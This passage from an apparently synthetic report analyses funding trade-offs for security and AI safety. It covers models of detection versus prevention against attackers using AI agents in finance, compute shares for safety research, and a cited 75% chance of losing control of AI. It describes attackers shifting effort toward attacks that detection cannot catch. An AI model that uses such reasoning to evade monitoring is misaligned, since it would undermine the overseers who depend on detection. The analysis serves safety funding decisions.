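With ten systems, the attacker's advantage is 10 if warnings don't carry over at all. If a tenth of their value carries over, the advantage falls by nearly half, to 5.3. It is 1.8 if half carries over and 1 if all of it does.

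A funder can't yet put shared detection on the list, though, because the model treats γ as given and doesn't include the cost of raising it. The ten systems in the formula also belong to one company, and competing companies may find sharing much harder. Bono adds that shared detection can't stop a break-in through a trusted supplier's software, only what the attacker does afterward. A pool of warnings would also have its own leak rate, since an attacker who got into it could see which methods the defenders had noticed.

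### A theorem against spending on detection

Detection looks much worse in a model of AI agents in finance. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider a defender who divides a fixed budget B between detection and prevention. Detection finds an attack under way and limits damage that somebody can still repair, such as an outage. Prevention takes a dangerous power away beforehand, for example by never allowing an AI agent to make large payments. If the defender spends S on detection, total risk is

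b · exp(−S) + λ(1 + δS) · exp[−2(B − S)]

The first term is repairable harm, which starts at b and falls with detection. The second is irreversible harm, which depends on the attacker's capability, λ (lambda). Prevention lowers irreversible harm, but detection raises it, because attackers who expect to be caught in one kind of attack shift effort to the kind that nobody can detect in time. The size of this shift is δ (delta).

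Nagaraj and Lee prove that the defender should spend nothing on detection once the attacker's capability reaches

λ* = b · exp(2B) / (2 + δ)

Above this threshold, any spending on detection raises total risk. They conclude that a defender facing a more capable attacker should cut detection spending sooner, and note that this is the opposite of the usual instinct.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends mostly on the fixed budget. Every dollar for detection comes out of prevention, so the theorem compares spending a dollar on detection with spending it on prevention, not with wasting it. This distinction matters if detection gets new money instead. The table, calculated for this report, sets b and B at 1 and λ at 5, which is above the threshold in both cases where detection takes money from prevention.

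| Spending on detection | Total risk if the money comes from prevention, δ = 0.5 | If it comes from prevention and attackers don't shift, δ = 0 | If it is new money, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 2.91 | 2.45 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 7.87 | 5.37 | 1.38 |

Detection raises total risk in the middle column even though attackers don't respond to it. The threshold there is 3.7, not much above the 3.0 when they do respond. Detection funded with new money lowers risk at first, unless capability reaches about 15, at which point even the first dollar does harm. So in this example the theorem mainly shows that prevention is a better use of the money. A funder who took it as proof that detection increases risk might turn down a grant that would have made the system safer.

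The threshold also depends heavily on the budget, B. Doubling B from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from 3.0 to 22, because a defender who has already bought a lot of prevention gains little from buying more. The advice to drop detection therefore applies mostly to defenders whose budgets are small relative to the threat they face.

The shift in the attacker's effort is the only part of the formula that resembles a leak. In the theorem it grows without limit as detection grows. Nagaraj and Lee derive the shift from a separate model in which the attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between detectable and undetectable attacks, and in that model the shift is limited. As detection spending goes from 0 to 4 in their example, harm from undetectable attacks rises from 0.15 to 0.40, which is close to its maximum, while harm from detectable attacks falls from 0.93 to nearly zero. Total harm falls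 from 1.08 to 0.40, so the attacker is worse off and the shift is displacement rather than a leak.

By this report's calculation, total harm rises in that example only if a unit of irreversible harm counts for more than about 3.7 units of repairable harm. For a collapse of the payment system, it might well count for more. A funder has to judge openly how bad a catastrophe is before using the theorem.

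Nagaraj and Lee also assume that detection can never stop an irreversible attack, because the final act takes no time. But many intrusions take days of preparation that someone could notice. If each unit of detection also stopped 63% of the irreversible attacks during preparation, the threshold in the example would rise from 3.0 to 4.9. If detection stopped enough of them, there would be no threshold. Nagaraj and Lee call all their numbers illustrative and say that nobody has yet estimated the attacker's capability, so a supervisor couldn't say today which side of the threshold a bank is on.

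### Dividing computing power in an AI company

AI safety budgets consist partly of computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that initially uses 50% of its computing power for research that makes its systems more capable, 5% for research that makes them safer, and 45% for serving customers.

The scenario covers the 18 months it takes AI to get from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. Without extra safety work, there is a 75% chance that people lose control of AI during this period, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later date. A regulator can divert computing power from customers to this research, but customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received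 over the 18 months.

| How the company does the extra safety work | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No extra work | 75% |
| A constant 14.8% of computing power | 58% |
| A high share at first, cut once | 52% |
| A high share at first, cut in several steps | 51% |

Customers lose no more under the last plan than under the constant one. It starts by putting over a third of computing power into safety research and is back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Early research is a better use of computing power because the knowledge protects everything that follows, and because customers lose less when the models are still weak and computing power is scarcer. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

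The company could also take the computing power from capability research. Gan compares the two sources by the danger removed per unit of services lost, much as the ranking rule compares programs. Slowing research removes 25% more danger for each unit of computing power moved, because safety knowledge has more time to build up. But it also delays the end of research, when customers would get the computing power research was using. In the baseline, taking computing power from customers therefore removes more danger per unit of services lost. If customers couldn't use the computing power freed when research ends, slowing research would remove more.

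Gan then considers a regulator that must fix the shares before anyone knows which of 13 possibilities describes how safety research works. In some, safety research is much less productive than expected. In others, it also advances capability, with each unit of computing spent on safety doing as much for capability as 0.2 units of capability research, which this report calls a leak rate of 0.2. The regulator wants to keep its worst regret small. This is the largest gap between the probability of catastrophe under its rule and the probability it could have reached had it known the truth.

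In the baseline case, the worst regret is 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether safety research advances capability would eliminate this regret, but learning whether the research is unproductive would not reduce it.

The second finding holds even though productivity greatly affects the danger. Under the chosen rule, the probability of catastrophe is 58% with normal productivity and 97% with a quarter of it. But information has value to a funder only if it could change a decision, and the regulator would choose the same shares in both cases. It already does as much safety research as the limit on lost services allows, and learning that productivity is low wouldn't give it a better option.

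Learning about the spillover would change the decision, mainly because the spillover leaves room in the budget for much more safety research. Customers get better models sooner, so they lose fewer services than the regulator had allowed for. The regret measures the missed chance to use that room. The spillover does little direct damage. With the chosen rule, it speeds up capability research by about 2%, brings the end of the period forward by about six days (calculated here from Gan's formulas), and raises the probability of catastrophe from 58.1% to 58.7%.

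So the result doesn't show that capability spillovers are dangerous, and it depends on how Gan defines the budget. A limit set in computing power rather than in lost services would not stretch in the same way. The model also contains only one company, and every plan ends at the same level of capability, so a spillover can change when things happen but can't strengthen a rival or a criminal. To address a funder's worries about rivals or criminals, the model would have to include a harm from spillovers that it now leaves out.

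Gan acknowledges the model's other limits. The model assumes how dangerous each level of capability is and measures services as an index rather than in money. The test also gives the regulator free and perfect information about the spillover, whereas a real funder would have to pay for a rough estimate.

### Estimating a leak rate

Even the size of a safety budget can be hard to establish. Gan reports that Anthropic estimated safety work at about 6% of its research computing, based on best-effort labels for a single week in 2026.

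A funder can estimate how much a program helps the attacker by asking how much the attacker would have had to spend to be equally strong without it. For a tool, the funder could hire two teams of testers to play the attacker, one with the tool and one without, and record how much longer the second team takes to do as well. (The method and figures here are this report's suggestions.) Suppose the tool cost $1 million and saves a team three weeks, at $20,000 a week. If five criminal groups are likely to use it, the leak is worth $300,000 and the leak rate is 0.3. If two of the five would soon have had something similar anyway, only three count, and the rate is 0.18.

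Testers can't imitate an insurgency, so for military aid or police raids, the funder could phase the program in, choose at random which districts go first, and compare them with the districts still waiting. Dube and Naidu had to study bases that the army had placed for its own reasons, and much of the argument over their results comes from that.

The funder should try to measure the attacker's strength as well as the number of attacks. An attacker with plenty of money may use a leak to save its own resources, as the raiders did in the ratio-form model, and attack no more than before. The leak rate estimated from attack counts alone would then be zero. The funder would notice the leak later, when it raised its defenses and the attacks did not stop.

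Testing an AI model's general abilities before and after applying a safety method measures only the method's direct effect on that model, not what other companies or criminals learn from its publication.

### What a wrong guess costs

A funder can choose correctly without an exact estimate of the leak. In the example with programs A and B, A should be funded first if its leak is below 5 units of harm per million dollars and second if it is above 5. A funder who believes the leak is 6 when it is really 8 still makes the right choice. An error matters only if the estimate and the true leak are on opposite sides of 5. In that case, $3 million goes to the wrong program, and the loss is 3 times the difference between the true leak and 5.

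| True leak from A | Funder's guess | Harm prevented | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 19 | 19 |
| 8 | 3 | 10 | 19 |
| 3 | 8 | 29 | 35 |

If the funder thinks leaks of 3 and 8 are equally likely, it should rank A by the average, 5.5, and put B first. It will then be wrong half the time, adding an average of 3 units of harm. A study that settled which leak is right would be worth up to about $670,000 of the $5 million. If the two possibilities were 6 and 8, the study would be worth nothing, because B would come first either way.

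Guessing the leak rate is more dangerous when a program increases harm at small sizes. In the leaky program from the earlier table, harm starts at 100 and the true leak rate is 0.5. Suppose the funder believes the rate is 0.1 and so expects harm to fall from the first unit of spending. A cautious start with 5 units looks safe because the funder expects harm to drop to 55, but it rises to 129. At 20 units the same mistake hardly matters, since harm falls to 20 instead of the expected 5.
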